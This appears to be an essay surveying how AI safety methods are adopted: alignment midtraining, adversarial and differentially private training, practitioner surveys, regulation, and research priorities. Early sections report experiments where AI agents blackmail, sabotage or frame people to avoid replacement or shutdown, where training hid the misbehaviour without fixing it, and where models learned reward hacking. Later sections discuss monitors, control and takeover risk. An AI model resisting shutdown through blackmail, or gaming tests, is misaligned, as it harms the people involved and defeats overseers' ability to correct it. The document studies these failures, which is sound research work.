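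The same approach worked on a more serious problem. In a test of agentic misalignment, an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and can do something harmful to prevent this. Li and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 41 million tokens of documents about why a model should accept being replaced, then on ordinary conversations that reflected those principles. This reduced the share of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%.

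The documents also reduced the fine-tuning needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and method. In one of the two models, however, fine-tuning on reasoning caught up once the researchers added enough data, so the advantage might disappear at a lab that does a lot of post-training.

Anthropic had already seen agentic misalignment in its own Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When Claude acted as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories.

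The team, which included Leike, first tried training Claude on scenarios much like the test. The percentages below are averages over three tests that gave the model opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that discuss values | 30 million | About 3% |
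| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing hard dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the last dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude what to do. Training on this data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much test-like data, even though Claude itself faced no dilemma and used no tools. It also gave the best overall result on a broader, automated check for misaligned behaviour. The broader check matters because training on the test can hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

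The quality of the advice mattered far more than the amount. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Skipping that step raised the rate of misaligned actions from about 1% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, which lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to existing safety exercises helped.

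None of this takes much computing. Training on 3 million tokens would cost about $2 at the rate Ettinger and colleagues paid for midtraining Olmo 3. Claude is presumably much larger, but even a thousand times that amount would be trivial for Anthropic. The work mainly took researchers' time, since they had to try many versions of the data to discover what to put in it.

Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. This clearly shows adoption, but it is poor evidence of how much each technique helped, because the company improved other parts of its safety training at the same time. Kutasov and colleagues ran controlled experiments, but mostly on older or smaller models.

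### Where the documents fail

Later experiments suggest that fine-tuning can easily override this kind of training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model of roughly 100 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

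A commercial lab could easily have that much conflicting data, because any reinforcement-learning task that rewards cheating teaches the opposite of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks encourage it.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules that it had only read about. They fine-tuned it on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. This smaller gain is discouraging for anyone hoping to prepare a model for situations that developers can't demonstrate. However, Baines and colleagues caution that labs may use better methods than the team could reconstruct from public sources.

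Two teams have tried inoculating models by training them on documents, which would protect a model during later training that the developer didn't control. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model's outputs then described cheating favorably, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. An inoculation prompt prevented the misalignment in the same setting.

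In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave when the token appears, but not otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave misaligned answers on 17% of broader tests, compared with 41% for a similar model that had not been trained on the documents. But the method required training on 300 million tokens of these documents, and it did not work reliably on a smaller model or a larger one. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which adds a sentence to the training prompts, did at least as well on most measures, so a lab that already uses it has little reason to switch.

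OpenAI has also tested an approach without the documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their experimental model did better on 44 of 53 other alignment tests than a model trained with the same amount of computing. Training only on conversations about health also improved behaviour in other fields. This approach would fit into an existing post-training run even more easily than midtraining would.

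### Is Claude "alignment pretrained"?

After *Teaching Claude Why* appeared, a long-standing advocate of alignment pretraining announced that Anthropic was now using the method. If that were right, a leading lab would have adopted a safety method at the most expensive stage of training. Another reader objected that Anthropic had added its documents after pretraining the base model, whereas Korbak and colleagues had changed pretraining itself in 2023.

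The advocate replied that the documents resemble pretraining text and that the model learns from them in the same way, by predicting the next token. Tice and colleagues also use "alignment pretraining" for documents added late. But the advocate conceded that "alignment midtrained" might be more accurate. That term is better here because the documents come after the main pretraining run and before reinforcement learning. Anthropic can therefore revise them without training a new base model. The advice on dilemmas comes later, as ordinary fine-tuning on chats.

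The label doesn't affect how Claude behaves, but it matters a great deal for what we can conclude about adoption. Anthropic's choice shows that a lab will add a cheap stage of training for safety, but not that a lab will change pretraining for safety. OpenAI's filtering of dangerous biology from its pretraining data is much better evidence for the second claim.

### From publication to use

The time between publication and use varies from several years to less than nothing.

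| Method | First published | First documented use in a product | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2017 | January 2021, early InstructGPT | About three and a half years |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | By November 2025, Claude | About a month at most |
| Anthropic's advice on dilemmas and constitutional documents | May 2026 | November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | In use six months before publication |
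| Model spec midtraining, as Li and colleagues describe it | May 2026 | None found | Unknown |
| Documents about good AI behaviour throughout pretraining | Early 2026 | None found | Unknown |

The InstructGPT date comes from Kube-Dojo's *The Alignment Problem*, which says an early version was in OpenAI's developer playground a year before it became the default. The delay for constitutional documents depends on which work is counted as the start of the idea. If it is the 2023 work of Korbak and colleagues, the idea took almost three years to reach Claude, though in a very different form.

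RLHF probably took longest because OpenAI had to hire raters, build reward models and learn to run reinforcement learning on language models. Later methods could build on that work.

Anthropic's ties to the researchers probably helped it adopt these newer methods quickly, as with its activation tools. Wichers and Ebtekar were in its fellowship programme when they worked on inoculation prompting, and Kutasov and Jermyn were writing about models their company had already released. Anthropic is the only company known to use either method in its products, so the rapid adoption isn't evidence that they have spread through the industry.

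Anthropic may also have used model spec midtraining in some form. Kutasov helped supervise that work, and the documents about Claude's constitution serve much the same purpose. Labs have little reason to spread such documents throughout pretraining, since adding them at the end works almost as well.

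## Adversarial training and private training among practitioners

Adversarial training defends a model against manipulated inputs, and differentially private training limits what a model can reveal about its training data. Both have far greater drawbacks than inoculation prompting because they make training more expensive and the model less accurate. Many organisations besides the leading labs can use them, such as banks and hospitals that train their own models. Since about 2020, researchers have been asking people in such organisations how they protect their models, so there is some direct evidence of why they hold back from using these techniques.

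### Training on the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A change too small to notice can be enough because the model adds up its effects across thousands of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight of about 0.01 in size, and an attacker shifts each number by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that favours the wrong answer. The total moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92, which may well change the classifier's answer.

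Adversarial training looks for the worst such change to each training example and trains the model on the result:

min over w of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(w, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, w stands for the weights, and δ is the attacker's change, which may not move any number by more than ε. Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a deep network, so the training software approaches it in steps:

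δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δ))

Each step moves every number by α in the harmful direction, then clips any change larger than ε. Finding that direction takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is about as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Seven steps plus the update therefore take about eight times as much computation as the update alone. At that rate, Olmo 3 32B would have cost $22 million to train instead of $2.75 million.

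Madry and colleagues, whose 2017 paper made adversarial training the standard method, tested it on small photographs in ten categories. Their ordinary network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 3.5% of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked photographs to 45.8%, but lowered it on unaltered ones to 87.3%, which meant over two and a half times as many mistakes.

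Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that adversarial training with a single attack step from a random starting point could protect a network about as well as training with multiple steps. This reduced the computation to roughly twice that of ordinary training, but the network still lost accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Adversarial training doesn't suit text as well as images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Developers of chat models can instead collect jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. People often call this adversarial training too, but it fits into ordinary post-training and doesn't take eight times as much compute.

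### Clipping and noise

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the outcome of training:

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

D and D′ are datasets that differ in one example, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce. ε measures how much privacy an example can lose, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail.

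To achieve this, the training software calculates a separate gradient g_i for each of the B examples in a batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds the gradients up, and adds random noise to the total:

update = (1/B) · [ Σ g_i · min(1, C / |g_i|) + noise ]

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of length 0.4 stays the same. Clipping prevents an unusual example, such as somebody's medical record, from dominating the update, and the noise hides whether that example was in the batch.

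When it was released in 2025, Google's VaultGemma, with a billion weights, was the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a negligible δ. Since e² is about 7.4, including a sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If an attacker had a 1% chance of extracting someone's diagnosis from a model trained without a particular sequence, including that sequence would raise the chance to at most about 7.4%.

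The guarantee covers a sequence, though, not a person or a fact. If the same text appears in k sequences, the factor becomes e^(2k). Google's data mixture could include a document up to seven times, and e^14 is about 1.2 million, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for such a document. The measured results were better. Sinha and colleagues took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or close matches, while every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

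### The cost of VaultGemma

Private training needs enormous batches because the software adds noise to every weight. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. For VaultGemma it was roughly

0.614 × √1,000,000,000 × C ≈ 19,000 C

where 0.614 is the noise setting that Google used. The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences can add up to 1,000 C at most, so the noise would drown them out. Sinha and colleagues used about 518,000 sequences per update, which reduced the noise to about 4% of the largest total the gradients could reach.

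Google trained VaultGemma privately over 100,000 updates, processing about 53 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Olmo 3 32B processed in its main pretraining run. VaultGemma has about 1/32 as many weights, and training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so Google used an estimated 30% as much compute as the Olmo run to train a far smaller model. VaultGemma was also much weaker than an ordinary model of its size.

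| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Gemma 3, a non-private model they used for comparison, also had a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't explain all of its advantage.

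The large loss on trivia makes sense because a model that can't depend much on any one document will struggle to learn a fact that few documents mention. The loss is harder to tolerate because privately trained models make up facts instead of answering "I don't know", as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that it almost certainly hadn't seen before. They asked it to write those 124 articles and checked each claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. After private fine-tuning at ε = 8, only 31.6% were, slightly fewer than the 32.9% for the model before any fine-tuning.

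At the looser setting of ε = 16, the figure was 33.8%. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning was not statistically significant on these articles, but it was on a set of science articles. Human raters agreed with the general trend. Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. VaultGemma also produced fewer correct facts than the ordinary Gemma models, at about the level of GPT-2, though this may be partly because it is a weaker model in general. Private fine-tuning did not seem to damage what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, so a developer could limit the harm by training privately only on the sensitive data, though this would leave the pretraining data unprotected.

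### Cheaper substitutes

An organisation can check inputs instead of retraining the model. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) lists feature squeezing as a defence. This technique simplifies an input, for example by reducing the number of colours in a picture, which often removes an attacker's tiny change. If the model gives very different answers to the original and simplified pictures, the software flags the input. The check requires an extra run of the model for each input but doesn't change the model's ordinary accuracy.

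Checks like this tend to fail against an attacker who plans around them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, say the same of adversarial training, which they group with input checks as a defence without a formal guarantee. Defences with a guarantee often lower accuracy and may require a larger model. A company could reasonably decide that none of these defences is worth much. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for changing the larger system around the model. For example, a bank might have a person approve every large payment, whatever its fraud model predicts.

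Software can compare each answer with the training data and block long matches to catch memorised text. But Ippolito and colleagues, cited in VaultGemma's paper, found that blocking exact copies gives a false sense of privacy, because a model can produce nearly the same passage with small changes. Developers can also filter for types of information. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google's cloud platform Vertex AI has a filter for personal information that customers cannot configure. This is a documented example of an add-on that addresses the same problem as private training, although it offers no mathematical guarantee.

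Ordinary changes to training also reduce memorisation. It fell from one non-private Gemma generation to the next as Google changed the architecture and training recipe. A developer who has seen this may see little need for a formal privacy guarantee.

### Why practitioners hold back

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as security, healthcare and government. When asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they didn't have the right tools. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, apparently by mistake.) Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on these systems.

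Mink and colleagues investigated the reasons in 21 interviews with data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing site without any mention of security. Nearly half had never heard of these attacks, and all but one had built no defence. Many didn't see security as part of their job. Even people who knew about the attacks could misjudge them. One engineer, whose company let customers query its models, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. People like this haven't yet considered adversarial training, so the computing it takes can't be their reason for not using it.

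Other practitioners know about the attacks but don't expect one. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners how likely an attack on their AI systems was in the next 12 months. About half (49.6%) thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. Twenty-four said somebody had already got around one of their systems, but only five described something that was clearly an attack on machine learning, and in two of those cases they doubted it was deliberate. Those who dismissed the threat of manipulated inputs mostly said that outsiders couldn't reach the data, that the attack didn't apply to their product, or that nobody had a motive.

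This may be complacent, but it isn't obviously wrong. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* and found that outsiders could usually either query a model and see its answers or not reach it at all. Much of the research assumes that attackers can send far more queries, or alter far more of the training data, than real systems allow.

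Madry and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Adversarial training gained 42.3 percentage points on attacked photographs and lost 7.9 on ordinary ones. If every mistake is equally bad, it pays only when the share of attacks a satisfies

42.3 · a > 7.9 · (1 − a)

which means that about 16% of all inputs would have to be attacks. If a mistake on an attacked input does 100 times as much damage, the share falls to about 0.2%. A company that filters malware might easily exceed that. A company that forecasts furniture sales probably wouldn't.

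Organisations that rent a model can't retrain it. Ten of the 28 organisations in Siva Kumar and colleagues' study used machine learning as a service, and one respondent said they expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Twenty-two of the 28 lacked the right tools. Even if those included all ten that rented, at least 12 organisations could have retrained their own models but still had no adequate protection. The obstacle is probably more common now that so many companies build on rented language models. People who download a model face a similar obstacle because, as *SoK* (2025) notes, they can't clean training data they don't have. That survey of defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, found that nearly 60% of published defences work after training and 33% during it. These figures describe what researchers propose rather than what companies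 use, and some defences that work after training still change the weights.

Practitioners do mention cost, but they rarely mean computing. Mink and colleagues' participants talked about short deadlines and the salaries of experts, which one participant put at "millions of dollars a year". The clearest complaint about retraining itself appears in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, for which Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at startups and small companies. One startup, which trained a model on videos of dogs, couldn't afford to train several versions and keep the best, as a richer company might. Each retraining on new data also made performance drop in ways it couldn't predict, so it retrained as little as possible. The startup wasn't considering a safety method, but it would have had the same trouble with one that required retraining.

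People worry more consistently about accuracy. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study who built financial models said the bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, because that would lose it money. When Kakkad and colleagues asked 12 professionals what would be most affected by security measures, 68% (presumably eight people) chose accuracy, 16% chose time and 16% chose overall performance. The sample is tiny, and the researchers recruited some of it at a 2023 conference, so it is less current than the 2026 publication date suggests.

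Broader recent work also points to obstacles other than computing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners lack training, consistent support from their organisations, and methods that suit their daily work. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) discusses the view that many defences exist but are hard to integrate, slow systems down or require new infrastructure. These problems affect add-ons as well. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants said they would look for a defence in a Python package or their cloud provider's tools, but none knew of one.

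Some organisations may use more defences than they realise. In 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight people described a measure that protects against attacks on machine learning, but they often thought of it as an ordinary part of building a model. A survey with questions only about "security" would miss some of these measures.

### Legal duties when a system changes

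Retraining a deployed model or adding a filter to it can bring new legal duties. The EU AI Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, needs a new assessment after such a change. A customer who makes the change may take on the provider's duties.

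This definition covers the whole system, not just the weights. A filter that rejects suspicious-looking job applications might meet it, because the filter could change who gets considered, while retraining that the provider had described in advance might not. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) leave filters out of their catalogue of 48 techniques but warn that regulators may still treat them as relevant changes.

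Under a separate test in the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This could penalise compute-intensive safety training. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a model with 5% of the original computing. Seven-step adversarial training would raise that to about 40%, which is over the threshold. Activation steering would stay far below it even if it changed the model's behaviour more, a weakness of the test that Afdideh and colleagues also mention. A separate filter doesn't modify the model, so the test wouldn't apply to it.

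In the United States, the maker of a medical device can give the Food and Drug Administration a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. A company could get permission in advance to retrain a tumour detector on each year's scans. If it later added a filter to reject blurry scans, and the plan didn't cover that filter, it might need a new submission because some patients would no longer get a result. Even temperature scaling might require one if the device alerts a doctor above 90% confidence, since it would change which scans trigger an alert.

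An add-on isn't automatically the easier choice legally. Most of the interviews with practitioners took place before the AI Act became law in 2024, so they can't show whether the Act has made companies more reluctant to retrain.

### Where private training found users

One well-documented use of private training is in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Xu and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word had differential privacy guarantees, and that future ones would need them. Each phone trains the model on its owner's typing and sends back only a clipped update, and Google adds noise to the combined updates. The guarantee therefore covers everything a phone contributes, which is much closer to protecting a person than VaultGemma's guarantee for one sequence.

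The keyboard avoids most of VaultGemma's problems. Its networks have only a few million weights, and a network with 4 million weights gets about a sixteenth as much total noise as one with a billion. Google can also average over a very large number of phones. Most importantly, a keyboard only has to learn common phrases. Being unable to learn rare facts makes a chatbot worse, but being unable to learn rare text helps keep a keyboard from suggesting a stranger's address.

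Google also had stronger reasons to protect this data than most developers have to protect web pages, because people type passwords and medical questions into their phones. It had trained keyboard models on phones before it added the privacy guarantee, so it didn't strictly need the guarantee to use the data. But the company controlled the whole training process, employed researchers who knew how to provide the guarantee, and required it for launching a new model. Mink and colleagues' participants had no such requirement. Some took privacy courses because clients demanded certificates, but none of those courses covered attacks on models.

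Differential privacy is more widespread if we count published statistics as well as models. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 reported deployments, and lists the US Census Bureau, Apple and the Wikimedia Foundation among the users. Statistics need far less noise than models do. An agency that published a single count of 10,000 people at ε = 2 would be off by about half a person on average. It would have to add more noise if it published many counts about the same people, but it would have no model to retrain. The true number of deployments may be higher than 42, because some of the 16 practitioners interviewed for the paper thought making the details public would take effort and carry risk.

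Adversarial training has no comparable list of deployments. In Mink and colleagues' study, only one participant remembered adversarial attacks being part of an assigned task. He worked for a defence contractor and said that his team saw them "all the time".

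## What the pattern implies for research priorities

Safety researchers who want to reduce risk have to consider whether anyone will use their work. If labs mostly adopt methods that fit into their existing processes, researchers could concentrate on developing more of those. But methods that are easy to adopt may not reduce risk much, and some dangers, such as the misuse of downloaded models, may have no convenient remedy.

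### A rough calculation

A simple way to compare two research projects is

value = chance of adoption × share of the risk removed if adopted

Suppose an add-on has a 60% chance of adoption and would remove 10% of some risk, for an expected reduction of 6%. If a training-time method has a 10% chance of adoption and would remove 50% of the risk, its expected reduction is 5%, slightly less than the add-on's. The two are equal if the training-time method's chance of adoption is 12%, and at 15% its expected reduction is 7.5%.

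These numbers are invented, and nobody can predict adoption well enough to tell 10% from 15%. The formula is more useful for deciding what to improve. One more percentage point of adoption adds 0.5 points to the value of the training-time method but only 0.1 to that of the add-on. One more point of risk removed adds 0.6 to the add-on's value and 0.1 to the training-time method's. So researchers with a powerful but rarely adopted training method should mostly work on making it easier to adopt, while those with a widely adopted add-on should mostly work on making it more effective.

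The formula ignores what labs would have done anyway. Anthropic, for example, built its own classifiers. If labs had a 50% chance of using a similar add-on without the research, the research raises adoption by only 10 percentage points, and its value falls from 6% to 1%. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that empirical safety research has a smaller counterfactual effect than highly theoretical work, which might not otherwise happen. A training-time method that no lab was going to develop could also have a larger counterfactual effect.

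The formula also compares the two methods as alternatives, although a lab can use both. If they fail independently, the remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, so the training-time method removes another 45 percentage points even at a lab that already has the add-on. Rathi and Radford think the combination could work better than that. They say data filtering should not be a model's only safeguard, and that their results on refusal training suggest the two kinds of protection can compound. Wei's argument about search tools suggests a smaller benefit, because a lab that monitors everything a model looks up gains less from filtering its training data.

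Finally, a safety method can give false reassurance. Suppose it makes each use of a model 10% less risky but leads the company to use the model 15% more. Total risk then rises by 3.5% (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). *When is AI safety research harmful* describes this danger. Models that do what people want are more likely to reach the market, and if safety is very hard, a model that seems safe at release probably isn't. The danger is smaller if failures get worse gradually, presumably because people have time to notice them.

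### Designing methods for adoption

Tice and colleagues, who trained models on stories about well-behaved AI, argue that labs are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple and only slightly reduces a model's general ability. They advise researchers to design techniques that fit into existing training pipelines.

Tice and a colleague also founded Geodesic Research, a British non-profit that develops simple training methods to hand over to the leading labs. Advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic help it design experiments that will persuade people inside those companies. Geodesic is moving away from full pretraining runs, partly because labs told it that changes to midtraining are easier to integrate. In a funding application, it said that one of the most likely ways it could fail was by producing research that labs never implement.

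In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, considered the harsher case of a careless company where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and the company would drop any of their safety measures that made other employees' work harder. He therefore favours methods whose complexity one team can handle without burdening the others. A monitor fits that description much better than a new architecture does.

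A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost every useful measure affects someone else's work, and that 0.3% of the computing was more realistic. The closest the commenter could come to an exception was checking the company's own use of its models after the fact, which is an add-on.

Methods that make a model better are the easiest to adopt. *The case for a negative alignment tax* urges researchers to look for more of them, and cites RLHF as a safety method that companies needed in order to compete, whether or not they cared about safety. One reader objected that safe AI may still be harder to build than dangerous AI, even if alignment work makes AI more useful on average.

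The most serious objection to designing for adoption is also based on RLHF's success. *What just happened?*, an essay whose author joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that practical alignment research sped up the development of dangerous AI. One example is WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Its developers could call it an alignment project because a model that can look things up may be more honest. According to the essay, ChatGPT inherited ideas and probably much of its code from WebGPT and InstructGPT, and its launch brought many billions of dollars into AI.

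Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disputes part of this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. The essay counters that people preferred InstructGPT to a model over 100 times larger. It leaves open whether faster progress was bad overall, but criticizes the researchers for accepting arguments that could justify almost any work on capabilities.

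Young, a researcher at Geodesic, has summarised a broader version of the argument without endorsing it: if poor alignment is starting to hold back more capable models, fixing it lets companies advance faster.

This objection applies mainly to methods that labs adopt because they improve the product. It applies less to a filter for questions about chemical weapons, which doesn't make Claude better at programming. But the filter isn't completely exempt, because under a policy like Anthropic's, a good filter can allow the company to release a model it would otherwise have to hold back.

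### Pursuing costly methods anyway

People can run open-weight models without any filter, so for these models the add-on in the calculation removes close to 0% of the risk instead of 10%. A training-time method with even a small chance of adoption is then worth more than the add-on. Researchers who worry mostly about open-weight models therefore have little choice but to work on what the weights contain.

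Costly methods may also become useful if governments start to require them, but the methods have to be developed first. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, also by Shlegeris, notes that people who want a law to mandate particular safeguards have to choose them in advance. If a disaster suddenly made politicians willing to act, nobody would have time to begin years of experiments on pretraining.

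Some methods also need fewer resources once researchers understand them, as happened with adversarial training and with Tice and colleagues' documents. If researchers had considered only methods that needed few resources from the start, they might never have found the more efficient versions of these two.

Weight-sparse networks, however, are still far too expensive for commercial use, and a researcher could spend a career on them without producing anything a lab would use. The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the worse that bet looks. In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one reader argued that the only safety techniques that matter are those labs deploy in time. Another replied that plans differ so much in usefulness that the best one may succeed in only a minority of possible futures. That argument supports pursuing research with a 10% chance of removing half the risk.

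Regulation may not favour training-time methods either. According to Redwood Research, outsiders can evaluate measures for controlling a model more reliably than they can evaluate its alignment. A regulator might therefore prefer monitors to changes in training, as many labs do. Data filtering for open-weight models could be an exception, because anyone can download these models and test whether the filtering worked.

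### Showing labs a problem they can't ignore

Researchers can also leave the choice of remedy to the labs. Observers attribute this strategy to Owain Evans's group, which helped discover emergent misalignment. The group studies how models learn, finds a failure that results from it, and demonstrates the failure so clearly that labs put their own staff to work on it. Evans looks for results that take a sentence or two to state, need few caveats, and don't depend on comparing tiny effects.

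The strategy has a good record. Emergent misalignment led to research on inoculation prompting, and Anthropic adopted both that method and activation oracles within months. The group also works through fellowship programmes, and some fellows later collaborate with labs or join them.

The case for outside researchers demonstrating problems rather than proposing remedies rests mainly on the premise that labs know their own training pipelines best and have the most resources. Outsiders who propose a remedy have to guess what will fit a lab's pipeline. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how a lab can respond to a demonstrated problem, although OpenAI found this one itself. During limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks, staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's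 alignment and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, then restored limited access.

But a clear demonstration is not always enough. Adversarial examples are among the most striking results in machine learning, yet years later only one of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had built a defence. Evans's group has an audience that is easier to persuade, because labs have staff who read this research and products whose reputations the failures could damage.

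Labs may also fix the demonstrated behavior instead of the underlying problem, as Anthropic seems to have done with blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5. And a lab that doesn't want to believe in a risk can usually find reasons to doubt it. Shlegeris expects the evidence of misalignment to be confusing enough that developers can partly discredit people's concerns. This problem is worse for failures that nobody can demonstrate safely, or that appear only in models more capable than today's.

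### Changing who pays

In a 2020 talk, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with an alignment tax. Researchers can reduce it by making safe methods more competitive or existing methods safer. Or people can get developers to accept it by persuading individual companies, negotiating agreements between them or passing laws. Designing for adoption is part of the first approach, but the second could make even an expensive method practical.

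Competition is the main reason to think companies won't spend enough on safety voluntarily. If every provider had to bear the same safety costs, customers couldn't avoid them by switching to a cheaper one. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that the problem extends to investors ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Investors may prefer a reckless lab because it spends more of their money on computing for capabilities and accepts profitable contracts that a cautious lab would refuse. The reckless lab might then ignore even convincing safety research, leaving mostly the cautious labs to bear the expense.

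The 2022 essay *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* compares this to the history of cars. Early cars were so dangerous that making them safer was part of making them useful. Later safety measures made driving less pleasant, and seatbelts were very unpopular when governments first required them. RLHF may resemble the early improvements, while private training or a strict data filter may resemble seatbelts.

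Rules can also fail to make AI safer. Redwood Research warns that a company under pressure from regulators, the public or its own staff will try to satisfy those people, who may have poor ideas about what makes AI safe. Lawmakers also have to anticipate lobbying and choose measures that inspectors can check. Suppose a law raises adoption of the training-time method from 10% to 90%. If companies implement it properly and it removes 50% of the risk, its value (adoption multiplied by risk removed) rises from 5% to 45%. If they do the minimum and it removes only 5% of the risk, its value is 4.5%, slightly less than without the law.

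A law could instead set a maximum level of risk and let companies choose how to meet it. In theory, they would pick the most efficient methods. Shlegeris doubts this would work. He expects the true risk of an AI takeover to be perhaps 10% or 20% a year, far above what a government would knowingly allow, so a company that reported an acceptable figure would almost certainly be wrong.

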